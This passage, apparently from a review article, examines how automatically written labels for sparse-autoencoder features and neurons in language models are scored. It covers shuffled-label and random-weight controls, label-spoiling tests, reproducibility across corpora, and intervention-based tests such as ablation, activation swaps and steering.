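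Gemini 2.0 Flash may also have used whether the middle token was marked as a cue. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when that token had no mark. For Llama the difference was 4 points, within the margin of error. Passages with an off-centre activation may be harder to judge, but that should have lowered Llama's acceptance rate too.

Chen also cut new 64-token passages for 49 features, placing the activation at a random position so that the simulator could not predict it from location. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation with the real labels was 0.331, of which 0.285 came from differences between tokens within a passage. When Chen shuffled the labels among the features, the average fell to 0.013. Llama 3.1 8B also did better with real labels (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019),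 so the labels clearly contain information about their features.

Chen didn't find that the cues change which features or dictionaries score higher. Features that scored well on Neuronpedia's passages also tended to score well on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In one published comparison, a dictionary of 131,000 features had a median fuzzing score of 0.76 and one of 16,000 had 0.73. Removing the cues changed the gap between them by only 0.004 when Llama was the scorer.

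Neither result rules out harm to other rankings. Llama didn't reproduce the published order of the two dictionaries even with the cues in place. When Chen added a cue to check that the ranking test could detect harm, the cue raised the scores but hardly changed the order of the features, so the test's sensitivity remains unknown.

I think shuffling the labels is the more informative control because it shows how much of a particular model's score depends on having the right label. The counting rule shows only that a score of 0.838 was possible without a label.

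### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

A second kind of control keeps the labelling method but replaces the trained model with a randomized one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomized versions of these models. In the first, they replaced every weight with noise of the same mean and variance as in the trained model. In the second, they kept the trained weights that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, and replaced the rest with noise in the same way. In the third, they used the weights from before training began. They labelled 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

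In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found that the scores could be used to distinguish trained models from random ones.

A network with random weights still applies the same calculation every time, so the word "stop" starts from the same vector wherever it appears and leaves a recognisable trace in later layers. An SAE can learn a feature that detects this trace, and "the word stop" would be a true label for it. Heap and colleagues checked this with another control that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and label scores fell to about chance. This also suggests that the scorer wasn't relying on a cue in the marks, because such a cue would have worked just as well in this control.

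The features in the random and trained models did differ, although the fuzzing scores did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random models, features tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things.

So a high-scoring label for a feature doesn't establish that the model has learned the concept. The result doesn't show that the labels are false, though, because a label describes when a unit fires, and that description can be true whether or not training produced the pattern. Heap and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion, and don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

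### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they initialised the decoder's feature directions randomly and kept each one close to its starting point throughout training. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions at random values and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

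In one control test, 200 features of each SAE on Gemma 2 2B were labelled, and the labels were scored by detection on 50 activating and 50 random passages. The average score was 0.90 for the normal SAE and 0.88 for the SAE with a nearly fixed decoder. For the SAE with a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

The first comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Labels of this kind describe when a feature fires, and the encoder that determines this was free to learn, so it isn't surprising that they scored almost as well. The restriction on the decoder was also fairly loose. Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A direction that meets this requirement can still have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to the starting one.

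The random encoder is the better control for labels about inputs, and scores fell a long way when it was used. Still, a sizeable minority of its essentially arbitrary features received labels that scored well. The label scores come from a single training run. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

In another experiment, they generated artificial data from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on it. All four reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. If something similar happens in language models, a label could accurately describe an SAE feature even though the model has no such feature.

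The usual measures of SAE quality also cannot replace a test of the labels. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted simulation scoring to image models by having a language model predict activations from captions of small image patches. The standard measures they tried, such as reconstruction quality and sparsity, did not correlate with one another or with the simulation score.

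### Spoiling a correct label

If a label is right, making it worse should lower its score. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the inputs that a correct label covers, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many, which makes it too broad.

The table shows what happens to a perfect label for a unit that fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs. Every formula gives the original label a score of 1.

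| Formula | Half the inputs removed | Inputs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Recall does not detect a label that is too broad, and precision does not detect one that is too narrow. Accuracy barely changes in either case, while F1 and correlation drop clearly in both.

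Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 scoring methods on image and language models, and only five passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

A score should pass these tests, but passing is not enough, because the tests add and remove inputs at random, while real labels tend to go wrong on related inputs such as "bus stop".

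### One label for many features

A label can pass all of these tests and still fail to identify its feature. McCann's collection of 722 hand-labelled features contains only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features share a label with at least one other feature. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" come from two models and 18 layers.

McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, and the missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features. Ordinary detection scores can't measure this loss, because every feature that shares a label can score well.

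Features that share a label may all be labelled correctly, since a model may well represent plural nouns in several layers. But a shared label can also be a sign that the label is too broad. The people who labelled these features left notes on some of them, and the notes for "plural nouns" include "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts". If a feature fires on plural nouns only in algebra, it needs a narrower label.

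McCann suggests dividing each label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This is easy to compute, but it would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01 even where the label is exactly right. The penalty is also easy to avoid with a synonym. The same collection has 19 features labelled "plural NPs" (noun phrases), which would be counted separately. McCann's other proposal, testing each label on texts that activate only one of two similar features, addresses the problem more directly.

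The 82% figure shouldn't be applied to SAE features in general. The most common labels in the collection nearly all concern singular and plural nouns and verbs, so it has far more near-duplicates than a random sample would. McCann expects automatic labels to collide even more often but hasn't tested this.

### Running the same test again

Scores also depend on choices unrelated to the unit. van der Ben and colleagues varied the corpus, the random draw of example texts, the explainer and the wording of the labels, and compared the effects with that of changing the type of SAE. Together, the four choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, for every kind of score and in both models. For simulation scores in Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The largest share for the type of SAE was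 11%, for detection scores in Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

These percentages don't prove that the scores can't be used to distinguish SAEs. The comparison covered three types of SAE, and if their features are about equally easy to label, the type should account for very little.

Random noise matters less for comparing averages than for choosing individual features, because it mostly cancels out in an average. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 250 features has a standard error of only about 0.013. But a change of corpus can shift all the scores together, and a larger sample of features wouldn't remove that shift. In Pythia-160M, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora, while the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69.

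The noise doesn't cancel out for individual features. Scores can legitimately differ between corpora, since a feature for programming code may have little to respond to in Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also compared the Pile and C4, which they treat as two collections of general web text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one overlapped with the ten best on the other less than chance would predict. Picking the "most interpretable" features from a single run is therefore largely random.

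Changing the explainer from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o mini changed the scores less. The intraclass correlations in the two models were 0.75 and 0.85 for detection, and 0.57 and 0.44 for simulation. The same model did the scoring throughout, so the experiment doesn't measure how much variation a different scorer would add.

### Checks a score should pass

Each of these checks supports a different claim about a score.

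| Change | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Replace the scorer with the best rule that ignores the label | The scorer does better than the rule |
| Shuffle the labels among the units | The score falls to the rule's level or below |
| Halve or double the inputs a correct label covers | The score drops clearly both times |
| Use texts that activate a similar feature as the inactive texts | The label still fits its own feature's texts better |
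| Draw new example texts | Intraclass correlation of at least 0.5, and top features that overlap at least twice as much as by chance |
| Randomise the model's weights | The score falls, if it is supposed to show what the model learned |

Chen proposes treating a score as evidence about a label only if it passes both of the first two tests. Neuronpedia's stored scores don't, because the counting rule beats them. The remedy is to change the passages rather than the scorer. Once the marks match, the counting rule drops to 0.5 and Llama's accuracy doesn't change. For simulation, Chen also recommends cutting passages at random positions and reporting the within-text part of the correlation separately.

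The thresholds for new example texts come from van der Ben and colleagues, who recommend this check as the test of stability that takes the fewest resources. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the way they chose the examples, the number of draws and the exact explainer.

The last check takes the most compute because it requires training another SAE, and it isn't needed to show that a label is true. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each of theirs. Shuffling labels is far cheaper, since scoring 500 shuffled labels costs about $3.40 at the price Paulo and colleagues give for fuzzing.

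## Testing labels by intervening on the model

A label can do well in tests on newly sampled texts and close negatives but still be wrong about how the unit affects the model's output. Those tests don't change anything inside the model, so testing a claim about the unit's effect requires an intervention.

### Replacing a neuron with its simulation

OpenAI tried a test of this kind in 2023, alongside its simulation score. The simulator predicts the neuron's activations from the label. The tester then runs GPT-2 XL with these predictions in place of the real activations and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. If the label captured everything about the neuron that matters to the rest of the model, the probabilities wouldn't change.

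Atkinson and Feucht give the formula for this *ablation score*, which in simplified notation is

score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average difference between the model's normal output probabilities and its probabilities with the simulated activations. D(mean) is the same difference when the neuron has its average activation on every token. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If fixing the neuron at its average changes the output by 0.010 and using the simulated activations changes it by 0.004, the score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6. A label that does no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

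Unlike a correlation, this score weights each wrong prediction by how much it affects the output. If a label leaves out some activations that don't affect later layers, the ablation score stays high. But the simulator still uses the label only to predict activations, so a label like "makes the next word start with a capital letter" would help it little. Ablation scoring therefore measures effects on the output but tests only the input claim. The ratio is also unstable for a neuron that hardly affects the output, since D(mean) is then close to zero.

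### Swapping activations between two inputs

Huang and colleagues test whether GPT-2 XL uses a neuron to carry the concept in its label. They start with a task whose answer depends on the concept. For the label "years", the task is to complete "The year after Y is", where Y is a year. They use only tasks that GPT-2 XL gets right on all the test strings, so a failure can't be due to the model being unable to do the task.

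Next they take two versions of the prompt, a *base* such as "The year after 2023 is" and a *source* such as "The year after 2000 is". They run the model on the source and record the neuron's activation at one token. Then they run it on the base, but set the neuron to the recorded value at that token. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year, or at least not by itself. This swap is an *interchange intervention*, and the label is right about the neuron if, for every pair of inputs,

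τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s))

Here b is the base, s is the source and z is the neuron's activation on the source. M(s) is the state of the whole model when it processes s, and M_{a←z}(b) is its state when it processes b with the neuron's activation a replaced by z. The function τ maps the model's state to its answer. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of pairs for which the equation holds. Huang and colleagues made 256 random pairs for each task from at least 30 strings.

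MLP layers spread a concept over many neurons, so Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons in groups. They sorted about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels into six broad concepts and wrote two tasks for each.

| Concept | Share of all labels | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert 2 miles to kilometres | Decide whether 1937 came before or after 1935 |
| Verbs | 9% | Put "play" in the past tense after "last night" | Continue a short sentence according to whether the verb takes an object |
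| Locations | 4% | Name the capital of Canada | Name the city where the CN Tower is |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose "she" to refer to Alice | Name the office held by Kay Ivey |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Put "play" in the past tense after "last night" | Name the day after Wednesday |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Choose "were" after "the trees, which" | Choose "they" to refer to the cats |

For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how confidently the labelling method assigned them that concept, then swapped the top K percent at once, for values of K from 1 to 100. In the first half of the model they made the swap at the tokens that name the concept, such as the year, and in the second half at the last token of the prompt.

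They compared the results with those for neurons chosen at random and for neurons chosen because they activated strongly on the concept's tokens in the test inputs and weakly on the other tokens.

On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by their labels changed the model's answer about as often as editing random neurons. The exception was numbers, where neurons chosen by label did better than random ones, but neurons chosen by correlation with the tokens did far better still.

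When Huang and colleagues swapped all the neurons together, the model's answers changed on every task, especially in the first layer. In the middle and later layers, the effect appeared only when they swapped several consecutive layers at once. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that correlated best with the concept (1,280 neurons) accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the predicted way.

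This last result is weak evidence against any one label. If a thousand neurons each carry the year and later layers add up their contributions, swapping one leaves 999 that still carry 2023, so the answer won't change even if all thousand labels are right. Swapping groups avoids this problem, but not for rare concepts. Only 0.1% of labels are about plurals, so even the top 1% of neurons must mostly have other labels, at least on average across layers, and a result close to chance is unsurprising. This explanation doesn't apply to verbs, which account for 9% of the labels.

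The correlation method had some advantage in this comparison, because it chose neurons using the test inputs, while GPT-4 wrote its labels without knowing the tasks. Still, the correlation method used only activations, the same kind of evidence GPT-4 had. So activations can help to find neurons that matter for a task, and much of that information was missing from the labels. Grouping the labels may have lost some of it too. A label about two-digit numbers and quantities counted as "numbers", although a neuron that fits it may have no role in comparing years.

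Failing one task also doesn't prove a label wrong, since the model might use the neuron for something else. Huang and colleagues treat one success as strong evidence for a label and each failure as slight evidence against it.

### Scoring the text that a feature produces

A swap test requires someone to design a suitable task for each concept, which is impractical for a million features. Paulo and colleagues developed an *intervention score* that needs no task, because it uses the text the model writes when a feature is strengthened.

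One example is a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its effect can be described in one word, but its inputs have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. The feature fires where the next words are likely to concern reputation, so to describe its inputs, an explainer would have to work out roughly what the model computes to make that prediction.

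To write a label of this kind, Paulo and colleagues take ten passages that activate the feature and cut each one off at the first token where the feature fires. They increase the feature's activation at that token and list the next tokens whose probability rises most. Llama 3.1 8B then summarises what the feature promotes. In an example from the prompt, the tokens include "4", "10" and "one", and the sample answer is "numbers".

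To score the label, they take 30 other passages, cut off in the same way. Gemma continues each passage by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature turned up. Llama 3.1 8B then reads each text, followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and computes the probability that the label comes next. The score is

S = average of [log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

where z is the label, i is a text written with the intervention and g is one written without it. If "reputation" is 20 times as probable after the text with the intervention, the difference is log 20, or about 3.0. The subtraction is important because all the passages activate the feature, so the model may be about to mention reputation anyway.

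The score would be easy to inflate with a very strong intervention. Turned up far enough, a feature can make the model write the same word every time, and then any explainer can describe the effect. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same intervention strength, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ q log(q / p)

Here p is a token's normal probability of coming next, q is its probability under the intervention, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a token normally has a probability of 0.1%. Raising it to 10%, while shrinking the other tokens' probabilities in proportion, gives a KL divergence of 0.37. Raising it to 100% gives 6.9. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues adjust the size of the intervention until the average KL divergence is within about 10% of the target.

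In layer 32, labels for the trained SAE's features scored higher than labels for the features of an SAE with random weights. They also scored higher than the same labels shuffled among the features, so the score depends on having the right label. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because these are closer to the output.

Paulo and colleagues also compared intervention scores with fuzzing scores and found a slight negative correlation in layer 32. The fuzzing scores were for labels written from activating texts, while the intervention scores were for labels written from effects. The correlation therefore shows that features whose inputs are hard to describe tend to have effects that are slightly easier to describe, as with the reputation feature. It doesn't show that labels with good fuzzing scores are wrong about effects. There was little correlation in early layers, where all the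 intervention scores were low. There was also little in the final layer, and Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### Matching a label to steered text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the same output test to labels written from inputs and labels written from effects, so the two kinds can be compared. They give the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and let it write up to 25 tokens while they hold the feature at a fixed activation. They use four strengths per prompt, again set by KL divergence, which produces 12 texts. They do the same for two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then receives the label and the three sets of texts, and picks the set that matches the label. The label passes if GPT-4o mini picks the set from the labeled feature, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

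This test is easier than it may look, because the two other features are usually unrelated to the one being labelled. If a feature makes the model write about tennis, the label "sport" will probably pass, and so might "leisure". A harder version could use features with similar effects, just as close negatives make detection harder. But a correct label can also fail if steering the feature has no noticeable effect within 25 tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the test as fairly noisy, and didn't separate the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses.

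### Labels written from effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual labels, written from the texts that activate a unit most strongly, with two kinds written from its effects.

The first kind uses *vocabulary projection*. At the end of a language model, a matrix W turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a *logit*, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Vocabulary projection applies this last step to the direction v that the unit adds to the model's vector:

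w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before W. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest, and describes what they have in common. This requires one matrix multiplication and no input text. However, it skips every layer between the unit and the output, and the labels are worse for units in early layers, which have more layers after them.

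The second kind uses *token change*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, first normally and then with the unit held at a high activation. They average the change in each token's logit over all positions and give the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. This takes more computation, but it includes the effect of the later layers.

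They also combined the methods in two ways, either giving the explainer all the raw evidence and asking for one label, or joining the finished labels together. The table shows the percentage of labels that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. A label passes the input test if sentences written to fit it activate the unit more on average than neutral sentences. The margins of error are 1 to 3 points.

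| Evidence for the label | Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream SAE | Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Strongest activations, best of several labels by simulation | – | – | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
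| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| Activations and projection | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
| Activations and token change | 67.0 / 61.9 | 56.4 / 46.2 | 37.2 / 68.0 | 87.2 / 41.7 |
| Projection and token change | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 72.4 / 44.3 |
| All three, one label | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
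| All three labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Labels written from activations did best of the three single methods on every input test. On the output test, labels written from effects did better for both kinds of Gemma feature and for the Llama neurons. For the Llama SAE features, however, labels from activations scored 71.8%, about the same as labels from token change and clearly better than labels from vocabulary projection. What activates these features may often be close to what they promote.

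For the Llama neurons, labels written from their strongest activations passed the input test 85.6% of the time but the output test only 36.9% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. If GPT-4o mini guesses whenever a label is no help, then the labels helped it pick the right texts for only about 5% of neurons. Choosing the label with the highest simulation score from several candidates raised the input result by about four percentage points and the output result by about two, which is close to the margin of error.

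The labels are only part of the reason for these low scores. Vocabulary projection uses the neuron's own output direction, yet its labels reached only 45.8%, equivalent to identifying the right texts for about 19% of neurons and guessing for the rest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the model's vector only gradually, so their units may be harder to steer. No label can pass the test if turning up its neuron produces no recognisable theme.

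Combining evidence helped most for the Gemma features. For the residual-stream SAE, labels each written from all three kinds of evidence scored about 10 points higher on the input test and about 16 points higher on the output test than labels written from activations alone. But for the Llama neurons, no combination beat vocabulary projection on the output test.

Joining the three finished labels gave the best output score for all three SAEs, perhaps partly because a joined label has more chances to match the right texts. If only one of the three parts correctly names the feature's effect, GPT-4o mini can still pick the right set, as long as the wrong parts don't fit the other texts. A person reading the label before steering wouldn't know which part was correct.

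Labels written from effects can also help with features that seem never to fire. These "dead" features, which make up as much as 29% of some Gemma SAEs, have no known activating texts to base a label on. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 of them, using for each one 150 sentences based on its output labels and 1,450 short sequences of the tokens it promotes or suppresses. This worked for 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. In most cases a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. The features that fired had seemed dead because the corpus sample lacked inputs that activate them, not because they were useless, and their effects often gave a clue to those inputs.

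### How often inputs and effects differ

One label can describe both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes only if the two are similar. Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared input labels, based on activations, with output labels, based on vocabulary projection, for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

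Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found an even lower share of matches. They used an AI agent to write separate input and output labels for 250 Gemma 2 2B features and kept the 215 for which both labels passed their tests. The two labels had different meanings for 70.7% of these features, but most of those pairs were related. Only 7% of features had inputs and effects with no established relation. One of these fires on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst" and "enquiry".

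How much the other differences matter depends on how someone uses the label. One feature fires on tourism and promotes names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. A person who steered with the label "tourism" would probably be satisfied. Another fires on currency terms and promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican", and someone who turned it up to get text about exchange rates could be surprised. Liu and colleagues count both as differences in meaning, so 70.7% is probably higher than the share of features whose input labels would mislead people in practice. They also sorted the features with help from a language model, and the line between "the same concept" and "a related concept" is partly a matter of judgement.

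Their output test is stricter than picking one of three sets of texts. They turn the feature up in a text that activates it, record which tokens become more or less likely, and ask a language model which of these tokens fit the label. The score is

S = coverage − penalty

Coverage is the share of the total logit increase that falls on tokens fitting the label. The penalty is the total logit decrease for tokens fitting the label, divided by the same total increase. Suppose a feature raises the logits of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "tall" by 1, and lowers that of "fierce" by 2. The label "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and has no penalty, so it scores 0.83. The label "adjectives" covers all 6 points, but "fierce" also fits it, so its score is a coverage of 1 minus a penalty of 2/6, or 0.67.

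On 100 features, labels from the token-change method averaged 0.28 on this score, and labels from the agent averaged 0.67. The agent had an advantage because it could revise its labels using the score, but its result still shows that words could describe a pattern in many of the effects. The choice of text may also explain some of the gap. The token-change method averages over random passages, while the agent usually intervenes where the feature is already active, and a feature may promote different tokens in the two settings.

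The penalty misses some labels that are too broad. If the feature had no effect on "fierce" or any other adjective outside the list, "adjectives" would still score a perfect 1.0, because the score doesn't count tokens that fit the label but that the feature doesn't affect. These tokens are the output equivalent of sentences that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

### Predicting effects from activations

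All these results leave open whether better evidence about activations could eventually make interventions unnecessary. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show mathematically that in general it could not. They study statistics that people use to find features linked to a behaviour, such as the correlation between a feature's activation and the model's answer. They compare these with the effect of an intervention, which for small changes is

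α = average of [Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

H is the model's internal activity on a prompt, and F(H) is the log-probability of the answer. Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to H, and the gradient ∇F(H) is the rate at which F changes with each number in H. The model's weights determine the gradient, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt.

One example has just two internal numbers, which are always equal on natural text. The output depends only on the second. The first is perfectly correlated with the output, yet changing it alone has no effect. Natural text can't reveal this, because the two numbers never differ there. An SAE feature can also correlate with an output without affecting it, if the feature always occurs together with something else that does.

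Guo and colleagues then tested how well each kind of evidence predicts the effects of interventions, using SAEs for GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma models. In 91–97% of the cases where setting a single feature to zero had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely. A linear probe, which predicts the answer's log-probability from the feature's activation, was right in only 17–35% of these cases.

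The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues counted these predictions as wrong, which is the main reason the probe's figure looks worse than guessing. Separately, for the features they selected, a small push typically had only 3–5% of the effect the probe implied.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the feature that a standard statistic ranked first to zero barely changed that probability. Setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

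The experiments didn't include written labels. But most explainers work from the texts that activate a unit. This is the same kind of evidence as a correlation, so the mathematical result applies to explainers too. An explainer may still guess a unit's effect correctly, as the Llama SAE results suggest, because the inputs that activate a unit are often related to its effect.

Gradients can check guesses about a feature's effect with little compute, but only for fairly small interventions. Guo and colleagues found that the gradient predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features when they steered by as much as each feature's highest observed activation. At five times that level, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half its size for most features. Anyone steering that strongly has to run the model at that strength to find out what it will write.

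## Whether activations or effects should decide a label's score

Researchers disagree about whether a label is bad if it predicts a unit's activations well but gets the unit's effect on the output wrong. The answer affects more than single labels, because Paulo and colleagues also propose using scores to train explainers, tune pipelines and detect poor SAEs. Tuning a pipeline on one kind of score should produce labels that are good at that kind of prediction and perhaps no other.

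### The case for activations

Most labels are based on texts that activate the unit, and they describe those texts. If a unit fires on all seven days of the week and on nothing else, "days of the week" is a true description of when it fires, even if no later layer uses its output. The label can still be right if turning up the unit doesn't make the model write about Mondays, because that experiment tests a different claim, about the unit's effect on the output.

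The input claim is also easier to check. A unit's activation on a given text is a fixed number that anyone with the model can compute, but the effect of turning the unit up depends on how far the tester turns it up, the prompt, and how many tokens the model then writes. Input tests can use ordinary text, while an intervention puts the model in an artificial state.

A label that predicts when a feature activates is often enough for searching and monitoring. Suppose a company wants to find French passages in its chat logs. It can find them with a feature that fires on French, whether or not the model uses that feature to choose the language of its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about predictors in general, that a useful one need not correspond to anything the model uses.

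### Encoded and used information

The case for scoring labels by effects starts from a distinction that Antverg and Belinkov (2021) drew for single neurons in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. Neurons *encode* information if someone can read it off their activations. The model *uses* that information if changing the neurons changes the model's predictions in that respect only.

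"On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models" studied a multilingual version of BERT, which represents each word with 768 numbers, called neurons. It ranked these neurons in three ways by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as tense. Two rankings came from probes trained to predict the attribute, and the third compared each neuron's average value on, for example, singular and plural words. The third ranking wasn't the best for predicting the attribute, but changing its top neurons affected the model's predictions more than changing those of the other two. So the neurons that encode an attribute best overlap with the neurons the model uses, but they aren't the same. Activations can still help to find the neurons a model uses, since the third ranking relied only on them.

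The distinction matters most to people who want to change a model, since OpenAI's labels were mostly no better than random choice for finding neurons to edit. Huang and colleagues also point out that one label can cover different functions. For example, "numerical values" could describe both a first-layer neuron that detects numbers and a middle-layer neuron that compares them.

Paulo and colleagues add that in highly capable models, a unit's inputs may be especially hard to describe, while its effect may stay simple. For example, a unit might fire when a step in a proof is wrong and make the word "however" more likely. An explainer would have to follow the proof to describe the inputs, but could describe the effect from a list of tokens.

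They also cite earlier work arguing that causal evidence holds up better on new kinds of data. A correlation between a unit and a topic depends on which texts are in the corpus, while the unit's effect runs through fixed weights. But the same weights can produce different effects in different contexts, so an output label can also fail on new text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that a direction associated with a concept could promote the concept in one context and suppress it in another.

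### When an intervention has no effect

Critics of intervention tests object that a null result for one neuron may only show that the function is spread across many neurons. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), gives an example with three SAE features in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Their labels concern philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three at the same setting kept the recipes' grammatical structure and filled it with placeholder words.

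Suppressing three features together can distort the model's internal vector more than suppressing one, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried random directions that distorted it by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions with the three features suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The size of the distortion therefore can't explain the result. None of the three labels would have led anyone to expect the placeholder text.

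A unit can also be in use yet seem dispensable when it is removed, because another component takes over. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence of backup components that are normally inactive but become active when another component is removed.

The prompt may be at fault as well. Shafran and Geva show that, for small interventions, the change in a concept's probability is approximately

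change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here v is the push, and J converts it into changes in the logits of possible next tokens. The vector r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, *capacity*, is how much the push affects the output overall. The second, *responsiveness*, is how much the concept's probability can change in this context. The third, *alignment*, is how much the push favours the concept's tokens over others, and it can be negative.

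If the concept's tokens have a total probability of m, responsiveness equals √(m(1 − m)). It is 0.03 when m is 0.1% and 0.4 when m is 20%, so the same push would have about 13 times the effect in the second context if the other factors were equal. A feature that promotes words about reputation may therefore have no visible effect in a recipe, where those words are unlikely. Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Shafran and Geva tested directions built from labelled examples rather than SAE features, but the formula applies to any direction.

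These are good reasons not to reject a label after one failed intervention. Testers can address them by changing units in groups, using several tasks and choosing prompts where the concept could plausibly come up. If the label still fails to predict any effect, it may accurately describe the unit's inputs, but there is no evidence that it will help with steering.

### When an intervention does too much

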